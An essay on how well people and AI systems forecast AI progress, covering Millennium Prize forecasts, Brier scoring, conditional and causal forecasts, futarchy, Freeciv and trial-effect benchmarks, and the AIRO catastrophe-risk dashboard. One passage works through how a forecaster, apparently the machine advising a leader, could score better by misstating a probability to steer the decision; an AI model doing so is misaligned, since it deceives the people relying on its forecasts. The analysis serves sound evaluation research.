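The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 top human and machine forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year.

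On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

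A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof while working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed every step.

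A 5% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. But Alexander gives no source for the 5%, so it is unclear who made the forecast and exactly what they were forecasting. The question's wording could change the score from bad to good, as a similar LEAP question from 2025 shows.

That question asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so. The Clay institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the Poincaré conjecture, the first of the problems to be solved, seven years passed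 between publication and the institute's announcement.

Mayland put the chance by 2027 at 2% because of the two-year rule. He said that finding such a detail was very satisfying because it let him give a more extreme forecast and eventually improve his Brier score. A proof from September 2026 cannot meet the rule before September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no", which would give his forecast a Brier score of 0.0004. But a leader who took his 2% as the chance that AI would be able to solve such a problem by 2027 would have been badly wrong.

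Todd calls his own estimate, 7% by December 2027, "woefully off". If he was answering the LEAP question, he too will get an excellent score for it. The 5% forecast would not have been sensible under Clay's rules, because no new proof could have met them within the year, so the forecasters were presumably thinking of the proof itself.

A third wording, in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires the AI to solve the problem while "operating independently" and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among only 17 forecasters was December 2035. Mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's agents and Alpöge worked with Claude, so someone could argue that neither proof qualifies.

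The exact wording of the questions does not explain the errors in the longer-range forecasts. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054, which was 28 years too late. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance of a solution by 2040, and the median expert and median superforecaster both gave about a 20% chance by 2030.

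Mayland was more optimistic, giving a 40% chance for 2030. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. Hassabis turned out to be about right on the date, although it was a rival company that solved one.

### Why short questions reward expecting little change

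Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* suggests one reason good forecasters might underestimate the pace of AI progress. On questions that resolve in weeks, "things will change more slowly than you think" is a useful rule, and forecasters who adopt it get better scores. Metaculus writes a version of it into the prompt for its own bots. The rule may be a bad one over many years, but forecasters may not notice the difference, because they often can't say where their intuitions came from.

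In a simple example, a quantity starts at 100 and doubles every six months. One forecaster says it will stay at 100. Another knows it is growing but thinks it doubles only once a year.

| Time ahead | Actual value | No-change forecast | Slow-growth forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 112 | 100 | 106 |
| 1 year | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 years | 6,400 | 100 | 800 |

After a month, the no-change forecast is 11% too low and the slow-growth forecast is 6% too low, errors that few people would worry about. After three years, the no-change forecast is too low by a factor of 64 and the slow-growth forecast by a factor of eight.

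Good scores on short-term yes/no questions can give no warning of a large error on a long-term one. Suppose a tournament asks every month whether a quantity will rise by at least 25% before the next month, and it never does. A forecaster who answers 2% each time scores 0.0004 on each of the 36 questions over three years. If the same habit had led that forecaster to give a 2% chance, at the start, that the quantity would grow tenfold in three years, and it did, the score on that question would be 0.96.

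Track records can be similarly misleading for rare disasters. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or other catastrophe. A forecaster who says 2% every year is exactly right, but will have a worse record than one who says 0% until a catastrophe happens. At that rate, twenty years will probably pass without one.

Todd's account of his own mistakes partly fits this explanation. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark scores in percentage points when ratios would have worked better. If a model family's score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the same proportional gain from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

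However, nobody has shown that the slow-change rule caused the superforecasters' errors, and superforecasters don't always follow it. In 2022 they expected more progress in climate technology than occurred. When LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide, Mayland started from 0.27% at the end of 2024 and doubled it every year, which gave 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%. Mayland thought the experts had paid too little attention to regulation and the difficulty of expanding from city to city.

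Extending a trend can also produce large errors. If the quantity in the table stopped growing after a year, a forecaster who extended its growth to three years would predict 6,400 when the answer was 400. A leader who switched from expecting little change to expecting every doubling to continue would predict AI's recent test scores more accurately but many other things less accurately.

### Bad luck or a consistent error

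Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, but he reports that some experts see no problem. Even well-calibrated forecasters who give each of 100 AI advances a 5% chance will see about five of them happen, and anyone who looks for failures afterwards will find them, including the Millennium Prize forecast, which became famous because it failed.

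This kind of selection can explain why there are striking misses, but it explains less well why nearly all of them are in the same direction, unless the people collecting them look only for underestimates. A calibrated forecaster should also have given a 95% probability to some AI advances that never came. Todd's list is less open to the selection objection than a single famous miss, because he also counts forecasts that came out within his stated range. By his count, three of his formal forecasts fell within the range and two missed, both because they predicted much slower progress than occurred.

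Other forecasting records look better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 AI scientists six years after they had predicted the dates of 32 milestones, and judged their overall view of the pace of progress "just right". An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

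Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, their forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI also described the forecast of 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, as fairly close, based on a reported result of 66.3%. That result was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the error.

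These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025, while most of the LEAP panel predicted a score for 2026 that AI had already passed by the end of 2025. Whether forecasters underestimated AI therefore depends partly on which ones a critic picks. Together, the records fit a tendency to underestimate how well models will do on hard tests, which has led to larger errors as progress has sped up. They count against a broader tendency to underestimate everything about AI.

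Settling the matter would require a complete list of a tournament's questions about AI progress, fixed before anyone knew the answers. Suppose the list contained 20 independent events that forecasters had given a 5% chance. If the forecasters were calibrated, there would be a less than 2% chance of four or more events happening. If such events happened 25% of the time, that chance would be 77%. Twenty independent events would therefore usually be enough to detect an error that large, but they are hard to find because a single new model can determine the answers to a dozen questions.

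The same forecasters' predictions on other subjects, at the same horizons, would show whether AI is especially hard to forecast. If they did as badly on energy prices or drug approvals three years ahead, the length of the horizon would explain the errors.

Changes in the forecasts can provide evidence sooner. Forecasters who expect to raise their estimate next month should raise it now, so a well-calibrated panel's revisions should be as hard to predict as the news. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. One upward revision may be a reasonable response to surprising news, but a long run of them would mean that the panel kept underreacting. Researchers could detect this from LEAP's repeated surveys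 years before its questions about 2040 resolve.

### From technology to politics

Some people forecast AI much better than the superforecasters did, and their record can be used to test whether skill transfers in the other direction. In 2021 Kokotajlo, who had earlier reviewed the Good Judgment Project's methods, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario for AI development over the next five years. Kokotajlo has since reviewed the scenario in an interview with the magazine Asterisk, and another writer has evaluated it on the online forum LessWrong. Nardo (2026) cites both reviews in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and concludes that the technical claims held up while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

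Kokotajlo expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to reason by writing notes to themselves, and then to act as agents in organised groups. His scenario put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which Nardo counts as correct. He also foresaw that by 2023 AI would earn enough to recoup training runs costing more than $100 million, and that chatbots would talk about their feelings and companies would shape what they said.

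The scenario also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, but Kokotajlo now thinks the surge was much smaller than he had feared. The internet did not split, as he expected, into ideological camps with their own software, such as a Christian coalition's internet. Censorship and personalised feeds did not sort people into bubbles as he had predicted. He says he was "probably just wrong" about whether AI would shift people's political views.

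The contrast is suggestive, but the scenario came without probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Its claims are also far from independent. Most of the technical successes follow from the belief that larger models would keep getting more capable, and most of the political failures from the belief that AI would quickly become a powerful tool for controlling what people think. Kokotajlo may have made one very good judgment and one bad one, which is too few to establish that technical forecasters are poor at politics.

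*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and a team of forecasters, adds a little more evidence. Todd reports that AI has moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which many readers had thought extreme. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Nardo notes that it had China centralising its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

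### If politics decides more

"Alpha", in Nardo's title, is investors' slang for an edge over the market. Nardo thinks technical forecasters had an edge because they took steady trends seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. He argues that this edge will be less useful from now on, because politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture will increasingly decide how AI turns out. Graphs of past progress can't be used to predict whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash, and against whom.

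Nardo sees another sign of the problem in how the scenarios have changed. *What 2026 Looks Like*, which one person wrote over a weekend, described a single course of events five years ahead. *AI 2027* took a team months and looked only two years ahead, so it ought to have been more precise, but it gave wide ranges of dates and two paths, depending on whether the AI companies coordinate. Nardo thinks this is because the forecasters had to cover subjects they are worse at predicting.

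That inference is weak, since a forecaster may give wide ranges to be honest about uncertainty. A single detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and a forecaster who has learned this will spread the probability over several outcomes. Nardo's main argument doesn't depend on the inference. A good record on computing power and test scores is not evidence of skill at forecasting elections or diplomacy, and the little evidence from the two scenarios suggests that the skill did not carry over.

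Political reactions to AI depend partly on what AI can do, so a forecaster who is wrong about the technology can also be wrong about the politics. Someone who expects modest progress, for example, will expect little public alarm and little pressure on governments to act. Superforecasters may therefore gain less from the change than their reputation for forecasting politics suggests.

Alexander ran into this difficulty with a treaty much like the leader's. He asked two machine forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on what their data centres were doing. FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander, who wants such a treaty, did not accept these estimates, partly because AI experts have done better than superforecasters at predicting AI.

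If Nardo is right, that is a poor reason for rejecting them, because AI experts have no comparable record of predicting what governments will sign. A better reason for doubt is that both probabilities depend on an assumption about how capable AI will become, which the headline numbers don't show. If the machines' forecasts assumed slow progress, they may understate how frightened the two governments would be and how strongly each would want to stay ahead of the other. The leader would need to know the machine's assumptions about AI and how its answer would change if progress were twice as fast.

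## Asking what a policy would do: conditional and causal forecasts

The leader can ask for a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome given that some other event happens, to learn how the machine's answer would change if AI progressed twice as fast. Deciding whether to sign the treaty requires a causal forecast, an estimate of how much signing would change the probability of an outcome, other things equal. People word the two questions almost identically ("If we sign, how likely is a conflict?"), but the correct answers can differ widely. The machine earned its reputation on benchmarks that score almost only unconditional questions, which have no "if" in them.

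### A treaty that does nothing

Suppose the treaty would bind two rival powers, and one power's leader wants to avoid a conflict between them over the next twenty years. An unconditional forecast gives the probability of conflict whether or not they sign. A conditional forecast gives the probability of conflict in the futures where they sign. A causal forecast compares the probability of conflict if someone brings about the signing with the probability if someone prevents it, with all else the same. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) write the unconditional probability as P(Y), the conditional probability as P(Y | X), and the probability if someone brings about the signing as P(Y | do(X)). The "do" marks an event that someone has brought about, rather than one the forecaster has only learned of.

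Suppose the probability that the rivals trust each other is 0.5. They sign the treaty with probability 0.8 if they trust each other and 0.2 if they don't. The probability of conflict is 0.1 with trust and 0.4 without it, and the treaty has no effect on it. The expected numbers in 1,000 such cases are as follows.

| | Sign | Conflicts after signing | Don't sign | Conflicts after not signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
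| Trust (500 cases) | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| No trust (500 cases) | 100 | 40 | 400 | 160 |
| All cases | 500 | 80 (16%) | 500 | 170 (34%) |

A perfectly accurate conditional forecaster would tell the leader that the chance of conflict is 16% if the powers sign and 34% if they don't. The treaty causes none of that 18-point gap. Trust between the powers makes them more likely to sign and also makes conflict less likely. If the leader could impose or block the treaty regardless of trust, the chance of conflict would be 25% either way.

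The error can also hide harm. If the treaty raised the risk by five percentage points in every case, perhaps because inspections led to quarrels, the conditional forecasts would be 21% with the treaty and 34% without it, and the treaty would still appear to prevent conflict.

The Brier score rewards the misleading answers here. A forecaster gets the best expected score on the two conditional questions by answering 16% and 34%. A forecaster who answers 25% to both, which is the figure the leader needs, scores 0.0081 worse on average whether or not the powers sign. So even an excellent record on conditional questions would not show that a machine can estimate a policy's effect.

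### Adjusting for trust

Within each row of the table, conflict is equally common with and without a treaty. A forecaster can recover the causal answer by making a separate conditional forecast for each row and weighting it by how common that row is:

P(conflict | do(sign)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25

The same sum for not signing also gives 0.25, so the estimated effect is zero. Forecasting experts suggested this approach to Alexander. Ten yes/no background variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many forecasts to ask of people, but a machine could make them at extra cost. At least one company already does something similar, although no study has measured how well it works.

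The hard part is measuring the right variables. If nobody can observe trust directly, a forecaster might use an indicator, such as whether the two leaders hold regular summits. If that indicator matches the true state of trust 80% of the time, adjusting for it shrinks the false effect only from 18 points to about 13. Adjusting for the wrong variable can also erase a real effect. If a treaty worked by building trust over its first five years, a forecaster who held fifth-year trust constant would conclude that the treaty did nothing.

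Alexander had earlier proposed the shortcut of asking the machine to treat the question as causal, even though nobody could grade the answer. The experts were unenthusiastic about that prompt. Alexander reports that FutureSearch added explicitly causal forecasts to its product after reading a draft of the proposal.

An ordinary conditional forecast suits questions where the "if" is a fact to discover rather than an action to choose. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* gives the example of how long a US restriction on an AI model will last if a genuine risk of foreign access prompted it. The leader's question about faster AI progress is mostly this type, since one government has limited control over the pace of progress.

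### The dispute over conditional markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use markets to choose between policies, an idea he later named futarchy. For example, traders could bet on a company's share price in two markets, one that refunds all bets unless the company dismisses its chief executive and another that refunds them unless the executive stays. The board then compares the two prices. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, apply the method to the risk of war if the United States does or doesn't move troops, and list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems.

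The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that this problem is fatal to the method. Suppose traders bet on whether there will be a nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and on whether there will be one if he doesn't. They would rightly consider the danger of American and Russian aircraft meeting. But they would also reason that a president who gave that order was probably inclined to take other risks. The price would combine the effect of the no-fly zone with information about the president's own inclinations, which he doesn't need a market to learn.

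Promising to obey the market doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. After a period of trading, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but B may be the better bet because traders might learn how it lands before trading ends. If they do, B's buyers will pay for the contract only if B lands heads, because if it lands tails its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

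Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, ran this market and announced that the truth about coin B would come out 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders bid coin B up to 90%. The article calls the case artificial, because real candidates rarely promise to reveal just before the vote whether they will start a war. It also describes a contest in which a conditional market chose moves at rock-paper-scissors and beat a human opponent 4–3, though random play would win such a match half the time.

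In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices are biased but says the bias arises when the decision depends on information that appears after traders set the price. Organisers can avoid this by letting people with inside knowledge trade and by announcing the moment of decision just before it comes. If nobody knows when the decision will come, organisers can hold a market at each possible moment and include "wait" as an option. In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson works through a range of hypothetical cases about a chief executive and finds that the bias would seldom lead a board to the wrong choice.

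Dynomight and Hanson agree on more than their titles suggest. Dynomight wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat them like observational statistics, and Hanson accepts that reading the prices naively can mislead people. They disagree about how often the bias matters and how easily organisers can remove it.

A machine that lacks the government's intelligence reports will treat a decision to sign a treaty as a clue to what those reports contain. Hanson's remedy is for the leader to supply the reports and ask just before deciding, so that the machine can infer less from the decision. But the treaty also needs the rival's signature, and the leader can't supply what the rival's government knows, so the rival's willingness to sign will remain a clue to its intentions.

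*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further than Dynomight and argues that a market can create the bias without any inside information. Its example is a proposed half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, built as a monument to prosperity. The bull would be a small waste of money, but if traders believe that the market would approve such a thing only when the economy is strong, approval becomes good news about the economy. Contracts that pay out if the bull goes ahead will be worth more, and the market will approve it. A rescue package for the economy could fail for the opposite reason, because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming.

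The argument shows that such beliefs can sustain themselves, though not that they usually do. Its best real-world evidence comes from Ford, which ran internal markets on whether customers would like particular car features if the company tested them. Prices in the low and middle range were much too optimistic, perhaps because traders saw a decision to test a feature as a sign of its merit. However, Ford may have cancelled the markets on features it never showed to customers, which would also explain why traders didn't bid the prices down.

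### Tossing a coin

Hanson suggests that a decision-maker roll two dice and, if both show one, flip a coin to decide on the policy. Traders would bet on what follows each option when the coin has chosen it. Because a coin toss reveals nothing about trust, the economy or a president's mood, the prices would reflect only the policy's effects. He also suggests a less burdensome version, in which the organisation randomly rejects 5% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted.

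Randomising a few decisions helps only if forecasters and traders can tell which ones they are. Suppose a coin toss settled 5% of the treaty cases in the earlier table. The gap between signing and not signing would shrink from 18 points to about 17 over all cases, but it would be zero among the cases settled by the coin. A reader of Hanson's post raised this objection to the 5% rule, asking whether the market wouldn't have to be conditional on the decision being random.

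Settling bets only on the random cases creates another weakness, according to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*. A bad contractor could bid up the market's estimate of its own work, knowing that the bets would almost always be refunded. If coin tosses decided 1% of cases and officials otherwise followed the higher price 80% of the time, the contractor could risk nearly 160 times the value of the contract and still break even. Traders who knew the contractor was bad would have to tie up just as much money for a 0.5% chance of collecting.

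Randomisation suits small decisions that an organisation makes many times. A government is unlikely to decide on an AI treaty at random, and doing so once would give only one outcome to learn from. Forecasters can build a record on the small decisions, but a leader who used that record to judge their treaty forecasts would have to assume that skill at estimating small effects transfers to a large one.

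### The branch that nobody takes

Suppose a model puts the chance of conflict over the next twenty years at 16% with a treaty and 34% without one. The treaty's predicted effect is the difference between the two. If a leader signs the treaty, the most we can learn is whether a conflict occurs with it in place. We can't check the no-treaty forecast, so we can't check the predicted effect either.

Conditional benchmarks also require writing many questions that will never be scored. If each of 500 questions depends on a policy with a 5% chance of adoption, the organisers should expect to score about 25 and discard the rest. The adopted policies will tend to be the popular ones, so the scored questions will be an unrepresentative sample.

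Scoring only the forecast for the option a leader chooses can reward bad advice. Suppose a leader must choose between a loose treaty with a 50% chance of collapse and a strict one with a 95% chance. If the forecaster reports those figures honestly, the leader picks the loose treaty, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead claims that the loose treaty has a 99% chance of collapse, the leader picks the strict one. The forecaster's expected score is then 0.0475, because the 95% forecast was honest and nobody checks the 99% forecast. Honest forecasts are sure to get the best expected Brier score only when the forecast can't affect which question gets scored.

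### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also alter the event it describes. Suppose a leader will take precautions only if the forecast chance of conflict is at least 30%. The chance is 50% without precautions and 10% with them. If the forecast is 50%, the leader acts and the chance falls to 10%. No single number is correct, because any forecast below 30% leads to a 50% chance and any other leads to a 10% chance.

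*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls this problem the "prophet's dilemma" and recommends conditional forecasts to avoid it. The machine can give a probability of 50% without precautions and 10% with them, and both numbers remain true whatever the leader does. The paper compares this to the climate projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which give future temperatures for several levels of pollution. But it adds that the forecast can influence the leader's choice, and so helps determine which of the two probabilities can be checked.

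Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. If officials and donors gave up on a US-China treaty because of the low probabilities that two machines reported to Alexander, there would be no treaty, and those forecasts would get excellent Brier scores. An estimate of 30% might have persuaded the same people to try. The leader, who can start or end negotiations, should be warier of such a number than an onlooker.

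Ordinary benchmarks contain almost no questions where the forecast can affect the outcome. For example, a machine's forecast doesn't affect whether a swimmer keeps a world record. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a machine would forecast when people act on its answers.

### How machines do on conditional questions

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. Alexander doesn't name the models or give their scores, so the size of the drop is unclear. The best models have also improved a great deal since then.

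The experts Alexander consulted expected models to improve gradually at conditional forecasting, with no sudden leap once they learned the concept. They would not guess whether current systems beat a person of average intelligence at it, but they thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a better answer in early 2027. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), which describes a system for writing forecasting questions automatically, also lists conditional questions about policies as a promising extension.

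Skill on ordinary questions did not fully carry over to conditional ones, even though the two kinds used the same subjects and probability scale and differed only by an added "if". Until the new benchmark appears, a leader has no good reason to assume that parity with superforecasters on ordinary questions extends to conditional ones, let alone causal ones.

### Replaying a game with one change

A computer game can show what would have happened under the option not taken. Lee and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, built ForecastBench-Sim on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization* in which several civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight. The researchers stop a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report of about 300 lines, with maps. The forecaster then answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilization will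 have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers then resume the game and score the answers immediately.

To create a causal question, they copy the saved game, change one thing, and run the altered copy. In trial runs, they switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They didn't base the change on how the game was going, so it can't be evidence of anything else.

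All nine models in the main comparison gave forecasts closer to the altered game's outcome when told about the change than when not told. The average gain was modest, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

A check on Claude Opus 4.5 is less reassuring. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added an "if" clause with no real content, but it rose to 0.360 with the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the change itself, not just to the word "if". But 0.360 is worse than the score for answering 50% every time. The information could still have helped the model if the switch changed the game so much that its original forecasts would have scored even worse.

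These tests also score the probability in the altered game, but the leader wants to know how much the change affects that probability. Measuring the effect requires many replays, because luck makes any two runs differ. If a change raises the chance of some event from 25% to 35%, 100 replays of each version would estimate the ten-point effect with a standard error of about six points. With 1,000 replays of each, the standard error would fall to about two points. Lee and colleagues propose repeated runs as a next step.

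The ordinary questions in the game give some evidence about longer horizons. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 at 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 and 0.264 at 210, so at 150 and 210 turns they did worse than a forecaster who always said 50%. Models that did well on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions also tended to do well in the game at 30 turns, with a rank correlation of 0.63 across 30 models. The correlation was 0.17 at 150 turns, which could be chance, but it was 0.48 at 210.

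The models also underestimated the chance of disasters. On questions about treasuries, one model estimated levels that the true figure had a 10% chance of falling below. By 180 to 210 turns ahead, the true figure fell below those levels about half the time.

Alexander argues for using Freeciv because the gap between a machine's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting might be about the same there as in the real world, even though the real world is harder to predict. That is plausible for one kind of mistake. A machine that confuses "civilizations that become republics" with "civilizations that someone turns into republics" would probably make the same mistake about countries that sign treaties. The researchers could test for this confusion in Freeciv by comparing altered games with a large collection of unaltered ones in which some civilizations became republics on their own. They have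 described that collection but have not released it.

Success in the game would be weaker evidence than failure. Freeciv's rules are public and fixed, so a model may have learned from them what a republic does, but there is no rulebook for the effects of an AI treaty. The computer players follow set rules and don't look for loopholes as a government would. Lee and colleagues warn that skill may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents. They also don't yet have a useful human comparison, because the ten people in their pilot did no better as a group than a forecast that gave every range of answers the same probability.

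### Forecasting the results of trials

Randomised trials answer causal questions about the real world. Researchers assign a programme to some people by lottery and estimate its effect by comparing their outcomes with those of the rest.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the registered plans for economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models had no web access, and the results came out after their training data ended. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about half a point on a school test with a standard deviation of ten points.

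Small errors are easy to achieve when most effects are small, so comparing Astra with simple rules is more informative than looking at its error alone. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models also gave ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result, and about 80% of them did. The ranges tended to be wider where errors were larger, which suggests that their width reflected how hard each effect was to predict.

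This is the best evidence so far that machines can forecast what an action will do. It is much stronger than the evidence from the Freeciv trials because the programmes were real. But each plan described the programme, the participants and the measure of success in detail, and forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. There is no such plan for a treaty still under negotiation. A treaty's effect also depends largely on how the other side reacts, while a programme for some households or schools seldom provokes a response from a rival state.

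People also have some ability to predict causal effects. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined human forecasts for 100 projects and found that they were informative but overestimated effects on average. Some people were consistently more accurate across studies. Expertise in the subject didn't help, and more confident people were less accurate. A leader who picks the most confident specialist to predict a policy's effect may therefore get a less accurate forecast.

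Most of those forecasts do not cover effects that take years to appear. To test forecasts of long-run effects, David Rhys Bernard, in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, offered forecasters $50 an hour to predict the results of seven trials that had each followed people for at least five years. The study grew to 25,980 forecasts from 511 participants. Bernard reported on Manifund, a site where researchers raise money, that experienced forecasters outperformed academics and lay people on both short-run and long-run effects.

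The result favours transfer, since people who had practised on ordinary forecasting questions also did better on causal ones with long horizons. But there were only seven trials, and thousands of forecasts about the same trial are not independent. The evidence also comes from people, not machines.

Most large policies have no control group. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) uses a statistical estimate instead to test forecasts about five rule changes in the fact-checking system of the Chinese social network Weibo. The researchers fit a model to activity before each change, use it to estimate what would have happened without the change, and count the difference between that estimate and what did happen as the effect. Language models and 12 people familiar with the system then forecast whether each measure would rise, fall or stay within 20% of the estimate. This makes it possible to score the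 forecasts, but the correct answers are only as accurate as the model. For Weibo, the model can be built from daily counts recorded before each change. For the treaty, someone would have to estimate twenty years of relations between the two powers without it, and people who disagree about the treaty would probably disagree about that estimate too.

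## AIRO and the probability of catastrophe

A leader deciding whether to sign an AI treaty also needs to know how great a danger the treaty is meant to reduce. On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of language models' forecasts about global catastrophes. At launch it showed a 6% chance that AI will cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050. Experts the institute had surveyed about three months earlier gave a median forecast of 2% on a similar question.

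### How the models make their forecasts

According to the launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute selects the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, and allows only one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

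Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits its probabilities. It also supplies a short explanation and the main sources it relied on, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard's headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts, which is the midpoint between the middle two.

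The models forecast the probability of catastrophes from any cause, catastrophes caused by AI, and human disempowerment, with deadlines from six months ahead to 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, about 830 million people today. Other questions cover smaller harms from cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics, and misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. Those questions have several severity thresholds, and economic damage can count in place of deaths. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, equivalent to $2.2 million per death.

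Because models don't get tired, the institute can collect forecasts from them for many more combinations of event, deadline and severity than it could from people, and can repeat the questions as news arrives. But the headline figure can change when a new model replaces an old one, even if nothing has happened in the world. Suppose the four forecasts are 1.5%, 5.5%, 6.5% and 7.5%, with a median of 6%. If a model that forecasts 7% replaces the one that forecasts 1.5%, the median rises to 6.75%. The institute publishes each model's forecast separately, so readers can check for this.

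### Higher estimates than the experts gave

The expert figures below are medians from the institute's LEAP panel. A dash means the launch post cites no expert figure for that deadline.

| Deadline | AI catastrophe, AIRO | AI catastrophe, experts | Any catastrophe, AIRO | Any catastrophe, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
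| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The machines and the experts disagree almost entirely about AI. Subtracting AI catastrophes from all catastrophes leaves 2.5% by 2050 for AIRO and 2.2% for the experts. (The subtraction is rough, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other.)

AIRO's figures also imply that the annual risk will rise steeply. The forecast risk is 0.01% in the first year, but the cumulative risk reaches 0.47% by the end of 2030, so the risk must average about 0.14% a year after the first 12 months, 14 times the first-year risk. From 2031 to 2050 it must average about 0.29% a year. Most of the forecast risk therefore comes from years in which AI may be very unlike anything described in the information available to the models today.

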